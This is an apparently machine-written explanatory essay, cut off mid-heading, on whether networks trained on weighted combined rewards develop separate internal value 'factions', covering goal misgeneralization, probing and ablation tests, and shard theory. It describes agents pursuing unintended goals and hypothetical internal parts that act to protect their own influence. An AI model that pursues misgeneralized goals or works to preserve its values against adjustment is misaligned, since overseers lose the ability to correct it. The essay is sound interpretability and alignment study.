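# Whether Neural Networks Trained on Combined Objectives Keep Separate Internal Factions

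## Training one network for several ends

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) routinely train one neural network to serve several objectives at once. Chatbot training, for instance, rewards answers that help the user and penalises answers that could hurt someone. It is an open question whether the resulting network has separate parts that each steer it towards one objective, or has a single aim that blends them.

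The question bears on an idea in Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008) about how advanced AIs could cooperate. Dai compared two AIs to two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each side knows things the other does not. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems, but they have to keep managers and staff from pursuing their own interests. Dai suggested that two AIs could merge without this last problem. They would build a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, which score every possible outcome, and give it everything they own. Each would only need to check, during construction, that the new AI would optimise the agreed function.

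*Value handshakes*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes an example by the blogger Scott Alexander in which an AI whose goal is to make paperclips has a 60% chance of winning a war against an AI whose goal is to make thumbtacks. Instead of fighting, both rewrite themselves as one successor that turns the universe into a 60-40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks.

Dai and Alexander assume that the founders can give the new AI a utility function they choose. Today's most capable AIs are neural networks, and nobody knows how to write a utility function into a large neural network. Developers choose what to train a network for and find out afterwards what the training produced.

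### How a network learns from reward

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) used a small network to steer an agent in a grid world, a simulated board on which the agent moves one square at a time. The network's input is forty numbers, which give the levels of four resources on each of the nine nearest squares and the current state of the agent's four needs. The network multiplies and adds these numbers, using about 1.09 million parameters, to produce four numbers, one for each direction of movement.

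Those parameters start out random, and gradient descent improves them. The training program measures the network's error, works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower that error, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this thousands or millions of times. No person picks the values, and it is hard to tell from them what the network has learned.

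Reinforcement learning measures success by reward, a number that the training program issues after each action. An agent's policy is the rule, stored in the network's parameters, that determines what the agent does based on what it observes. Training adjusts the parameters so that the agent collects more reward. Once training stops, the parameters stay fixed and the agent follows the policy without receiving any reward.

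### Apples and water

Take an agent in a grid world with apples and water. Objective A pays 1 for every apple, and objective B pays 1 for every drink. The designers give A a weight of 0.6 and B a weight of 0.4, so the merged objective, the one training target made out of both, is

r = 0.6 r_A + 0.4 r_B.

A and B stand for the goals of two AIs that agreed to merge, and the weights for the terms they settled on.

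Suppose an episode ends when the agent reaches the apple or the water, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, a common way to favor earlier rewards. An apple five steps away is then worth 0.6 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.354, and water two steps away is worth 0.4 × 0.9², or 0.324, so the best policy walks to the apple. If the apple is one step farther away, its value drops to 0.319 and the best policy walks to the water.

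The weights on two goals need not match how much of each a policy achieves. When apple and water lie equally far away, the best policy takes the apple every time, and it would do the same with weights of 0.51 and 0.49. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, warn engineers that doubling the reward for a power system's output need not double the output. Similarly, if Alexander's successor maximised 0.6 times the number of paperclips plus 0.4 times the number of thumbtacks, using material equally good for both, it would make only paperclips.

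### Three ways to combine objectives

The simplest way is to add the rewards up, as above. With fixed weights, this is mathematically the same as ordinary reinforcement learning on one reward, as *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes. The learning rule then gets a single number per step. Tajmajer (2017), in *Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values*, gives the example of a cleaning robot that receives a negative reward and cannot tell from it whether it hit a wall or let its battery run down. In the grid world, the two rewards happen to differ in size (0.6 and 0.4), which reveals their source, and the agent can also see what it picked up. The source is harder to identify when training chatbots. A human rater may prefer an answer because it is truer, more cautious, politer or shorter, and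 many training schemes combine all those reasons into one score, as Zhou, Chen and He (2026) point out in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*.

The update to the parameters is a sum as well. Write θ for the parameters, η for the size of a step, and J_A and J_B for the apple reward and the water reward that the policy can expect to collect. One step of training is

θ ← θ + η (0.6 ∇J_A + 0.4 ∇J_B),

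where ∇ stands for the direction of steepest improvement. Every parameter gets one nudge, made of the nudge that would help with apples and the nudge that would help with water. Where they agree they add up, and where they oppose each other they partly cancel. The rule does not set some parameters aside for A and others for B, though it does not stop such a division from forming either.

Developers of language models often mix data instead. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, put mathematics problems and chat requests into the same batch. They scored mathematics by whether the final answer was correct and chat with a scoring model. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a developer's report on its language models, describes drawing on four domains at every stage of reinforcement learning. The equivalent in the grid world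 would be a training run in which 60% of the episodes have only apples on the board and 40% have only water. On average, the parameter updates would resemble those from the weighted sum. But the agent would never meet apples and water together, so training would not determine which it chooses when both are present.

The remaining way is to train on one objective after another, first apples and then water. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* advises against this, arguing that gains in one domain erode what the model learned in earlier ones. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), another report on a language model, trains sequentially anyway, but orders the stages to limit this damage and repairs some of the remaining damage with another round of training.

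*CARE-RL* (2026) reports a sequential run in which a small language model's score for following instructions rose from 28.7 to 38.6 in the first stage, then fell to 36.7 over two further stages on chat and mathematics, losing about a fifth of the gain. The order of training also affects the results. Cai and colleagues found that a model trained on mathematics first scored 9.6 points lower at chat than a chat-only model, whereas one trained on chat first scored only 1.3 points lower at mathematics than a mathematics-only model. *When Domains Interact* (2026) likewise reports better results when mathematics comes before science than the other way round. Mixing the two kinds of training did not remove the interference in Cai and colleagues' experiments. The updates for mathematics and chat often conflicted, and even a mix of 90% mathematics produced a model that was worse at mathematics than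 one trained on mathematics alone.

These results concern skills, and getting worse at following instructions doesn't mean a model has acquired a new goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) comes closer to studying goals. Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object of one shape and colour in a maze, retrained copies of them on a different object, and observed which of two objects each agent went to in new mazes. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, swapping the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. However, each stage had only one goal object, so the study had no jointly trained agent for comparison.

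The best evidence on whether training in sequence differs from training on everything at once is about facts rather than goals. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) taught a language model facts about people under made-up names, in six successive batches. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity, to tell names in the first batch from names in the last. The probe was right more than 90% of the time on names it had not seen before. After the language model was trained for thirty more passes over all the data, shuffled together, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, still above chance. When the researchers mixed the data from the start, the probe scored 50%, the same as guessing. If goals behave at all like facts in this respect, two AIs that train a fresh network on the weighted sum of A and B should expect a different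 result from an AI that already pursues A and then retrains itself to pursue B as well.

### The training objective and the learned aim

These methods select for behaviour that scores well in the training situations, and do not put an aim into the network directly. Many different policies can score well in those situations. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two parameter settings that both perform well on the training data but produce different behaviour in other situations. Training may find either one, depending on the kind of network and partly on luck.

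One of Shah and colleagues' examples resembles the case of apples and water. An agent in a grid world receives a reward of 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact but bring no reward themselves. Shah and colleagues trained the agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters are almost always present and shields are useful. They then ran it for 200 steps. Later in these runs, the monsters were often gone, but the agent kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. The reward was correct throughout and never included anything for shields. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, which were long enough to include some time without monsters, did not have this problem.

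*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a similar case from a video game, where an agent rewarded only for collecting a coin learned to go to the end of the level, which coincided with collecting the coin during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes the intended objective, which is the reward used in training, from the behavioral objective, which the agent appears to optimise in a new setting.

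The apples-and-water agent could go wrong in the same way. If both things are always brightly coloured, a policy of walking to the nearest bright object may score almost as well as one that weighs apples at 0.6 and water at 0.4. The agent may also learn a context-dependent goal, such as going for water only near the edge of the board, because the water happened to be there in training. Since the network may not learn the goal its reward specifies, Dai's single check is not enough either. Founders who verify that the training reward is 0.6 A + 0.4 B still have to examine the network.

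Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a model when its behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well, and they explicitly do not require the model to represent that goal internally. By that standard, an agent can have a goal that no part of its network represents, so such behaviour alone cannot show what the network contains.

### Two predictions

One prediction is that several value-holding components survive training. A value-holding component is a part of the network that tracks one kind of outcome and pushes decisions towards it across many situations. The trained agent would have one for apples and another for water, and their combined push would determine its moves. Shard theory, on which an agent's values grow piecemeal out of its history of rewards, supports this prediction. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a forum post, allows for a "kludge"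 of motivations, perhaps one for each reward function the developers used. Another post, *Selection processes for subagents*, suggests that whatever gave brains their subagents, if brains have any, may also operate when neural networks train. If the prediction is correct, an agent whose apple component is switched off should ignore apples but still walk to water.

The rival prediction is that the network learns a single blended objective. It would still have to recognise apples and water, but both would feed one estimate of how good each move is, and no separate part would promote moves toward apples as such. *The behavioral selection model* also gives a reason to expect this, because a patchwork of narrow motivations does worse in unfamiliar settings than one general motivation, so continued training on varied tasks should favour the general one. There is also a theorem that, under certain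 assumptions, every efficient compromise between two parties maximises some weighted sum. An agent with a single blended objective could make the same moves as an agent with two components throughout training.

The difference matters when describing a merged AI as a parliament, in which delegates for different value systems vote or bargain over decisions. Philosophers devised the moral parliament for people unsure which ethical theory is right. The model is harmless shorthand for the founders' agreement in a merger, with 60 seats for A's delegates and 40 for B's. But as an account of how the merged AI makes decisions, it seems to require components that still hold their own values after training and can influence the outcome. A network with one blended objective would have no component that could act as B's delegates, and B's goals would enter only as a weight of 0.4 in a calculation.

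Designers can build separate factions into a system. Tajmajer gave each objective its own network, rescaled each network's ratings of the possible moves to run from 0 to 1, and added the ratings together to choose a move. This can fail, as in his example of a robot nearing a wall. One network rates left, straight on and right at 0, 0.6 and 1, and the other rates them at 1, 0.5 and 0. Straight on has the highest total, 1.1 against 1 for each turn, so the robot drives into the wall. To fix this, he had each network also rate how much the current decision matters to its objective.

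Dulberg and colleagues compared an agent of this design, with one learner for each of four needs, to a single network of the same total size trained on one combined reward. Halfway through training, they fixed one need's reading far from its target. The agent with four learners still kept the other three needs under control, but the single network no longer did. The reward formula may explain some of this difference. It put all four deviations under one square root, so with one need stuck 15 units off, correcting a one-unit error in another earned about 0.002 instead of the 1 it would otherwise have earned. The four learners were also separate because the researchers built them that way. A merged AI produced by ordinary training, with one network and one reward, has delegates only if training happened to create them.

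## What would count as an internal faction

Calling part of a network a faction is a strong claim, and it is easy to mistake weaker claims for it. For the agent that collects apples (A) and water (B), there are five claims to distinguish, each stronger than the last.

| Claim | What it says about the agent | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trade-off | It gives up apples for enough water, and water for enough apples | Vary the distances and record its choices |
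| 2. Readout | Its internal activity holds separate information about A and B | Train a probe for each |
| 3. Removal | Either pursuit can disappear while the other survives | Ablate (switch off) one part, then the other |
| 4. Pursuit | A part pushes towards its own outcome in situations unlike training | Alter or ablate the part on new kinds of board |
| 5. Rivalry | A part responds to the other part and protects or extends its own influence | Give the agent a way to change the balance between them |

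A part that passes the pursuit test is a value-holding component, but it must also pass the rivalry test to be a faction in the full sense.

The trade-off test is the easiest to run and reveals the least about the network, since any agent that maximises 0.6A + 0.4B passes it. But an agent's choices can sometimes rule out a fixed weighted sum. The forum post *Why Subagents?* discusses agents with incomplete preferences, which do not rank every pair of outcomes, and *Selection processes for subagents* takes from it the idea that a committee may describe such an agent better than a single utility function. Suppose someone offers the agent two drinks for one of its apples. Under the merged objective, the drinks are worth 0.8 and the apple 0.6, so an agent maximising it accepts. A committee in which each side has a veto refuses, because the apple side would lose. But an agent with a single rule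 against giving up any of either resource would also refuse.

### Information a network holds but does not use

A probe shows only that some information is present inside the network. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a probe may pick up something that merely correlates with its target, and that later layers may never use what it finds.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could read the number of open brackets from the network's activity, but deleting that information did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage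 points, compared with about 1 for a random link. Other interventions suggested that the network did use information about the number of open brackets to determine where that link should point. Deleting information in one place can therefore fail to reveal that the network uses it elsewhere.

Probes can also fail on parts of a network that affect its output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network that counts the objects in an image. They used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run into another. In the middle layers, they copied the activity at one object's location from a two-object image into a run on a one-object image. The answer changed from one to two, even though probes read the count poorly in those layers. In the last layers, probes read the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activity at the same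 location changed nothing.

The merged agent may have learned where the water is in order to walk around it, so a probe that finds "distance to water" in the agent does not show that water attracts the agent.

### Taking one pursuit away

The removal test comes from neuroscience, where researchers look for a double dissociation: damage to one region impairs one ability and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, applied this test to networks trained on eleven simple tasks. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. In one type of network, ablating chosen neurons gave a double dissociation score of 0.00 for these two tasks. The researchers then ablated directions in the activity, each a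 weighted combination of many neurons. Directions found by rotating the axes gave a score of 0.37, and allowing directions that were not at right angles raised it to 0.47. Two functions can therefore be separable even when they share all their neurons.

Those functions were skills, and the test needs extra care with goals. If researchers ablate the part of an agent that recognises apples, the agent will ignore apples and walk to the water even if it has a single blended objective, just as it would if it had lost a separate value for apples. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to check that the altered agent can still locate apples and use them for something else, such as landmarks.

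Even a clean double dissociation may not reveal two parts with different functions. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) damaged a network that pronounces written words by way of their meaning. Some damage mainly hurt concrete words and other damage mainly hurt abstract ones, although the network had no separate component for either. According to McClelland and Lupyan in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, this happened because concrete words had more features of meaning and so made better use of the network's feedback connections, while abstract words depended more on its forward connections.

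McClelland and Lupyan got a similar pattern from a single network that learned past tenses, by impairing it before or during training. With 80% of its connections missing, it scored 75% on regular verbs and 22% on irregular ones. With its connections intact but the regular ending hidden 60% of the time, it scored 38% on regular verbs and 97% on irregular ones.

Researchers could misread the apples-and-water agent in the same way. If apples were usually far away in training and water was usually near, damaging the part that plans long routes would stop the agent from reaching apples but not from drinking. Damaging the part that handles nearby squares might stop it from drinking but not from reaching apples. The two parts would be specialised by distance, and neither would hold a value.

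Double dissociations can also arise by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with one mechanism in which the apparent double dissociations came from the tails of a bell curve. Researchers who try many ablations and report the most striking pair will find double dissociations even when the network has no separate mechanisms. To guard against this, they can test the chosen parts on fresh data and compare them with random parts of the same size.

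The ablation method may matter too. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than replacing their activity with values from other inputs. But in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), three ablation methods gave consistent results about which neurons in a large language model served which domain of knowledge.

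### New situations and rivals

A part could pass the removal test and still encode only a habit, such as "turn left when something red is on the left". The pursuit test therefore uses boards that were not used in training, such as ones with green apples or an apple behind a door. A part that holds a value should keep steering the agent towards apples by whatever route is available. Researchers can also write a false apple location into the part and see whether the agent walks there. A similar method has been used to steer a network trained to find cheese in mazes.

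*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because behavioural measures depend on a prior definition of goals and agents, and internal measures depend on how researchers interpret the network's states. This is a good reason to keep claims about internal factions narrow. For example, two laboratories can check whether a component pushes the agent towards apples on twelve specified kinds of board, even if they disagree about whether the component has a goal.

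Networks often compensate when a part is weakened, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) mentions as the "Hydra effect". Compensation for a weakened apple part would therefore not be enough to show rivalry, because a backup may take over after any damage, whether or not a rival caused it.

A better test gives the agent some control over its own balance. Suppose the board has a tile that swaps the weights on A and B inside the agent for the rest of the episode, and the agent has learned what the tile does. An agent with a single blended objective will avoid the tile, because the swap leads to fewer apples and a lower merged score. An agent in which an apple faction outweighs a water faction will also avoid it. Ablation separates the two cases. If there are factions, the agent should seek the tile when researchers ablate the apple part and avoid it when they ablate the water part, because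 each part favors the weighting that gives it more influence.

### Five hard cases

A chess program can score each position by adding a number for material (the pieces it still has) to a number for the safety of its king. Such a program will give up a pawn to protect the king, and anyone can read the two numbers separately. If one term is deleted, the program still plays for the other. The king-safety term also favours safe kings in positions nobody has seen before, so it passes the pursuit test, at least within chess. It does no planning of its own and relies on a search procedure it shares with the material term, which shows that a component can hold a value and still be very simple. The term fails the rivalry test because no move on the board changes the weights on the two terms, and the search procedure holds no information about those weights.

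A thermostat that heats below 19 degrees and cools above 24 passes the removal test, since either function works when the other is disconnected. But it fails the trade-off test, because a room is never too cold and too hot at once, so the thermostat never trades one aim for the other. One could equally say that it has a single aim, to keep the room between 19 and 24 degrees. It also doesn't pursue warmth in new situations, since it keeps sending the same signal if the heater breaks.

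A network with one output head per reward is harder to classify. The heads share every layer except the last. One head estimates how many future apples each move will bring, and another estimates how much future water. The agent picks the move with the highest weighted sum of these estimates. The heads pass the trade-off, readout and removal tests by design. They could fail the pursuit test, since the apple head may have learned to give high estimates for bright objects rather than for apples.

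On an ordinary board, neither head affects the other's weight. If the board includes the tile that swaps the weights, stepping on it leads to more water, so an accurate water head rates the tile high and the apple head rates it low. The heads then pass the rivalry test, although training adjusted them only to make correct predictions. By the definition used here, they are factions, though weak ones. Tajmajer's design could also allow rivalry, because each objective's network also rates how much a decision matters to that objective, and a network whose ratings were too high would gain influence.

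A mixture of experts has several subnetworks and a router that chooses which of them handle each input. The experts often divide up the inputs rather than the aims. For example, one might handle the left half of the board and another the right half, so switching off either would reduce the collection of both apples and water. If the router happened to send apples to one expert and water to another, the pair could pass the removal test. Experts also compete during training, in the sense that one that does well may receive more inputs. This competition happens through updates to the router, and an expert that loses inputs does not change its output in order to regain them.

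The last case is a person torn between a craving for drink and a resolve to stay sober. On a calm morning she pours the wine away so that the craving will have less power over her in the evening. This looks more clearly like rivalry than anything in the four machines. The evidence that the craving and the resolve are separate parts is much weaker, because nobody has removed the resolve and left the craving intact. Economists have modelled such struggles as a game between successive selves, but also in ways that reduce to a single decision problem. *Reward Is Not Enough*, a forum post on brains and AI, gives a milder example. Its author knows that a narrow footbridge is safe but turns back anyway, and blames his brainstem. The parts conflict in that example, but neither acts to reduce the other's influence.

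The same post points out that separate aims need not produce a struggle. Its author would happily own a copy of the game-playing program AlphaZero without wanting to change its "goals", even though he does not share them.

### The same choices from different parts

Choices cannot show which parts produced them, and a little algebra shows why:

0.6A + 0.4B = 0.5(A + B) + 0.1(A − B).

The left side describes an apple part and a water part. The right side describes a "total" part, which weights apples and water equally, and a weaker "difference" part, which counts apples positively and water negatively. On the earlier board with the apple farther away, the apple part gives the apple 0.354 and the water part gives the water 0.324. The total part gives the apple 0.295 and the water 0.405. The difference part then adds 0.059 to the apple and subtracts 0.081 from the water, so the scores are again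 0.354 and 0.324. The two descriptions give the same scores on every board, as do endless others, such as 0.4(A + B) + 0.2A. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) adds up the logarithms of subagents' probabilities, and that sum can also be split in different ways.

Economists face this problem when they study groups. In *The Microeconomics of Efficient Group Behavior*, Chiappori and Ekeland (2009) found that one generally cannot recover the members' preferences from what a group buys, even assuming its decisions are efficient. One can if each member has at least one good they do not consume. The matching assumption for the agent is that one part ignores water and the other ignores apples. That would leave 0.6A and 0.4B as the only solution, but whether the network has such parts is what is in dispute.

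Inconsistent choices are also weak evidence of internal factions, because a set of imagined selves, each with its own ranking of the options, can account for any behaviour. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler studied choices that no single ranking can explain, and worked out how many rankings are needed if each choice only has to fit one of them. Some number is always enough, because if every option is at the top of some ranking, any choice fits at least one ranking.

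Causal evidence from ablation helps distinguish the accounts, because they predict different results. If the agent has separate parts for apples and water, it goes for water when the apple part is removed. If it instead has one part for their total and another for their difference, removing the difference part makes it treat apples and water alike, while removing the total part makes it approach apples and back away from water.

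But researchers may be able to produce all of these results in the same network. Suppose one neuron carries A and another carries B. Setting the first to zero removes the apple part. Replacing the two values with (A − B)/2 and (B − A)/2 removes the total part just as completely, and leaves a score of 0.1(A − B). The total and difference axes are the apple and water axes rotated by 45 degrees, so a method that allows rotations, like Saha and colleagues', could find either pair.

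In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how many different explanations can fit the same network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 different subnetworks that each computed XOR perfectly, and each could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of such explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates. A network with several objectives may therefore be somewhat less ambiguous than one with a single task.

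*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found this ambiguity in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, although the different circuits were interchangeable in function. In the language models that *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested, alternative groups of neurons were more common when the model's confidence in its answer was low. If the same holds for agents, the ambiguity will be worst on boards where A and B nearly balance, which is also where a contest between factions would be easiest to see.

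The way the parts change can help decide between the two accounts. If the agent becomes thirsty, the weight on water (B) rises and the weight on apples (A) stays the same. On the apple-and-water account, one part has changed. On the other account, the total has grown and the difference has shrunk by the same amount, which would be a strange coincidence if they were separate parts. A part that changes by itself in ordinary use is a better candidate for a unit than one that exists only when a researcher calculates it by subtraction.

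Training history can supply similar evidence. Suppose saved copies of the network show that an apple part formed while only apples earned reward, and stayed in place after water was rewarded too. Then it is natural to divide the network into an apple part and a water part. A network trained on the weighted sum from the start has no such record, so founders who merge their AIs by joint training lose one of the better ways to find out how the merged network is divided.

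### How many aims to expect

Training a network on two objectives, A and B, need not give it two aims. With equal weights, the merged objective is 0.5(A + B). The difference between A and B cancels out, and a single aim of collecting anything collectable satisfies the merged objective. An agent that heads for whatever is brightest also has a single aim, though neither A nor B specifies it.

The number of objectives can also grow. Shah and colleagues' agent, for example, kept collecting shields that brought no reward. *Selection processes for subagents* makes the same point about evolution, which selected for the persistence of genes and produced people who behave as if they had many different objectives.

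Sometimes a designer with one purpose needs two training signals. *Reward Is Not Enough* gives the example of a young songbird that must learn to sing well. Rewarding good singing gives a bird that sings badly little reason to practise, though it needs practice most, and rewarding bad singing teaches it to sing badly. Evolution solved this by training two parts of the brain differently. The part that controls the notes gets more reward the better the song sounds, while the part that decides how to spend the day gets more reward for practising the worse the song sounds. Both signals help the bird learn to sing well, so counting reward signals would wrongly suggest that it was built for two opposed aims.

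### Whether selection could build agents inside a network

*Selection processes for subagents* goes further than separate aims. It suggests, for five reasons, that training might produce "agent modules" that each act on coherent preferences. Such modules would pass the pursuit test. The post adds that they might in effect cast votes or make trades, which comes close to rivalry. Its author calls the post rough thoughts and does not consider it settled that even the human brain has subagents.

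The first is speed. An animal that meets a predator may have to prepare both to fight and to flee before it knows how strong the predator is, so it helps to have two modules planning in parallel. The post proposes an experiment in which a network receives the deciding fact only at its last layer, to see whether the earlier layers have prepared two policies. Such modules would have different plans but share the aim of staying alive, so they would not be an A part and a B part.

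Simplicity is a better argument for separate values. A small circuit constrains fewer parameters than a large one, so many more settings of the network's parameters contain it. Training may therefore be more likely to find several small circuits, one per goal, plus something that switches between them, than one large circuit that handles every goal perfectly. This depends on how much the goals have in common. For example, collecting apples and collecting water need nearly the same navigation, and according to the post, modules with different utility functions could share one model of the world. The separate parts may then be as small as the terms in the chess program.

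A related argument is that goals that matter only some of the time favour separate systems. If finding food always matters and hiding from predators matters only occasionally, learning a second system may be easier than rebuilding the first. For merged AIs, this applies more to training in stages or on alternating kinds of episode than to training on a fixed weighted sum, where both goals are present at every step. The post leaves open whether subagents form only when the pressures come one after another.

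The post also suggests that a network that has to predict other agents may develop working models of them. But a model of an agent that seeks water does not by itself make the network seek water. The post raises the question of when such models would start to influence the network's own decisions, but does not answer it.

Its last reason is that some tasks go better when one process attacks the work of another, as when a critic looks for flaws in a plan. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* also found that division can help, in agents built with one subagent per need. But a critic can improve a plan without seeking any power over the planner.

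None of the five gives a part much reason to protect its influence, and training on a merged reward discourages it from doing so. If the water part pushed the agent onto the tile that swaps the weights, the merged reward would fall and later updates would weaken that push. Rivalry is more likely where different parts learn from different rewards. *Reward Is Not Enough* recommends this design for safety. One signal would train the part of an AI that invents a solar panel and another the part that talks to people, so that the AI's enthusiasm for solar panels does not cause it to mislead people. The paper accepts the risk that parts trained this way could "start trying to trick each other, or hack into each other".

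## Shard theory and the growth of several values

Shard theory gives a reason to expect several values inside one learner, even one trained on a simple reward. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in 2022 to explain human values, and it has since been applied to AI by them and others. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, describes someone whose brain issues a reward when they see a friend smile. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend, and the person becomes more inclined to seek out friends. Pope and Turner call such an influence on decisions a shard. A shard grows from similar past rewards and becomes active in situations like those where it formed.

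### From sugar to juice

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who comes to value juice. They assume that most of the local wiring in her brain starts out random, and that her brain learns in two ways. It predicts what it will sense next, which gradually gives it a model of the world, and it strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to reward.

Suppose a baby's genes supply a circuit that issues a reward when she is hungry and tastes sugar. She happens to grab a pouch of juice and drink from it. The reward makes her more likely to do the same the next time a pouch is in front of her, and soon she reaches by reflex for any pouch in the middle of her view.

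As her model of the world improves, she can represent a pouch that is behind her. One day she turns round and sees it, and her old reflex to the sight of a pouch gets her the juice. The reward now also strengthens turning round when she believes there is juice behind her. A concept in her world model can therefore trigger juice-seeking, which used to require the sight of a pouch. After many such episodes, she has a collection of influences, called the juice shard, that grew from sugar rewards and steer her towards juice. When she learns to plan, the shard also affects which plans she adopts.

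Pope and Turner stress that the shard is about juice, not reward. The reward strengthened the computations that were active when the baby reached for the pouch, and those involved pouches, not predictions about the sugar circuit. An adult with a strong juice shard would therefore refuse a wire in her brain that triggered the sugar circuit directly, because she can foresee that she would drink less juice.

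Other rewards produce other shards, and each shard is strongest in situations like those where it was rewarded in the past. Pope and Turner use this to explain why most people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give the price of the shoes to save a child far away. The rewards that made them care about children mostly came when they were with children in person.

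### What "bidding" means

Pope and Turner describe shards that are active at the same time as "bidding" for plans. Literally, this means that an active juice shard changes the brain's activity in ways that made juice-drinking plans more likely in the past. The bidding involves no currency, and the shard need not contain any information about other shards.

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who summarised and criticised shard theory in December 2022, pointed out that it does not specify what form the bids take, how much weight each shard has or how the bids combine into an action. Different rules would lead to different behaviour. Suppose the apples-and-water agent can go left to an apple, right to water, or up to a square from which it can soon reach either. The apple shard rates left, up and right at 3, 2 and 0, and the water shard rates them at 0, 2 and 3. If the ratings are added,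 the agent goes up, because up totals 4 and the other moves total 3 each. If the strongest single bid wins, it goes left or right and never up. The same is true if the agent follows one shard at a time, chosen by a lottery that favours stronger shards, as in a toy model of Chan's.

*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) describes shards as loosely connected subnetworks in a neural network. Each is more active when the current situation more closely resembles those that led to reward. The shards compete through a function such as softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to one. With the totals of 3, 4 and 3, softmax would make the agent go up about 58% of the time, left about 21% and right about 21%.

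The additive version has a simple formula. Write g_A(c) for how active the apple shard is in situation c, and b_A(m) for the support it gives to move m, and likewise for water. The score of a move is then

g_A(c) b_A(m) + g_B(c) b_B(m).

If g_A and g_B were always 0.6 and 0.4, and the shards' ratings were accurate estimates of future apples and water, this would be the merged objective. In shard theory, g_A and g_B change with the situation, in ways that reflect where past rewards came from. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope called shards "contextually-activated decision influences" and contrasted them with a consistent standard that applies to every outcome.

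*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* gives an example of how such a model could fail. Suppose researchers propose that an agent looking for cheese in a maze has a shard for cheese and a shard for the upper right corner, whose strengths depend on the distance to the cheese. If no consistent function from situations to bids accurately describes the agent, the proposal is wrong. But the researchers could propose different shards, so one failure would not refute the theory.

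### The argument applied to apples and water

The case for several values rests on four premises:

1. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and does not by itself create a desire for reward.
2. Rewards earned in different situations strengthen different computations.
3. Computations that lead to similar rewards attach to a shared concept, such as "apple", and steer towards it.
4. These groups of computations stay distinct as training continues.

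If all four hold, the trained agent has several values, each strongest in situations like those in which it grew.

The clearest case is an agent that earns its two rewards in different places. Suppose 60% of its episodes have only apples and take place on grass, and 40% have only water and take place on sand. The agent gets apple rewards only on grass, so the sight of grass may come to help activate the apple shard. On a new board with both apples and water, the agent's choice should then depend partly on the ground. On grass, it might walk to an apple even when the water is so much closer that the merged objective favours the water. No fixed pair of weights on apples and water would explain a preference that changes with the ground.

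The prediction is much weaker when every board has both apples and water. The agent is still pursuing different things when the two rewards arrive, so two shards could form, but the same surroundings would activate both. The reward would also strengthen computations that compare the two. If one apple and one drink are available, the best policy under the earlier weights and discounting is to take the apple unless the water is at least four squares closer. A circuit that applies this rule belongs to neither A nor B. If apples and water always lay on the same square, there would be no reason to expect more than one shard.

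A single rewarded goal can also produce several shards. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner imagines rewarding an AI for reaching a diamond at the end of each maze, game or other task. He expects its strongest shard to concern diamonds, with separate parts for acquiring, approaching, seeing and making them. He also expects shards for power, games, human approval and reward. To stop the AI from valuing shiny objects in general, he would sometimes replace the diamond with a sapphire, some chairs or a shiny white object, and penalise the AI for approaching the substitute. The founders of a merged AI would need similar contrasting examples to get a shard for apples instead of one for bright things.

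### Whether agents learn to seek reward

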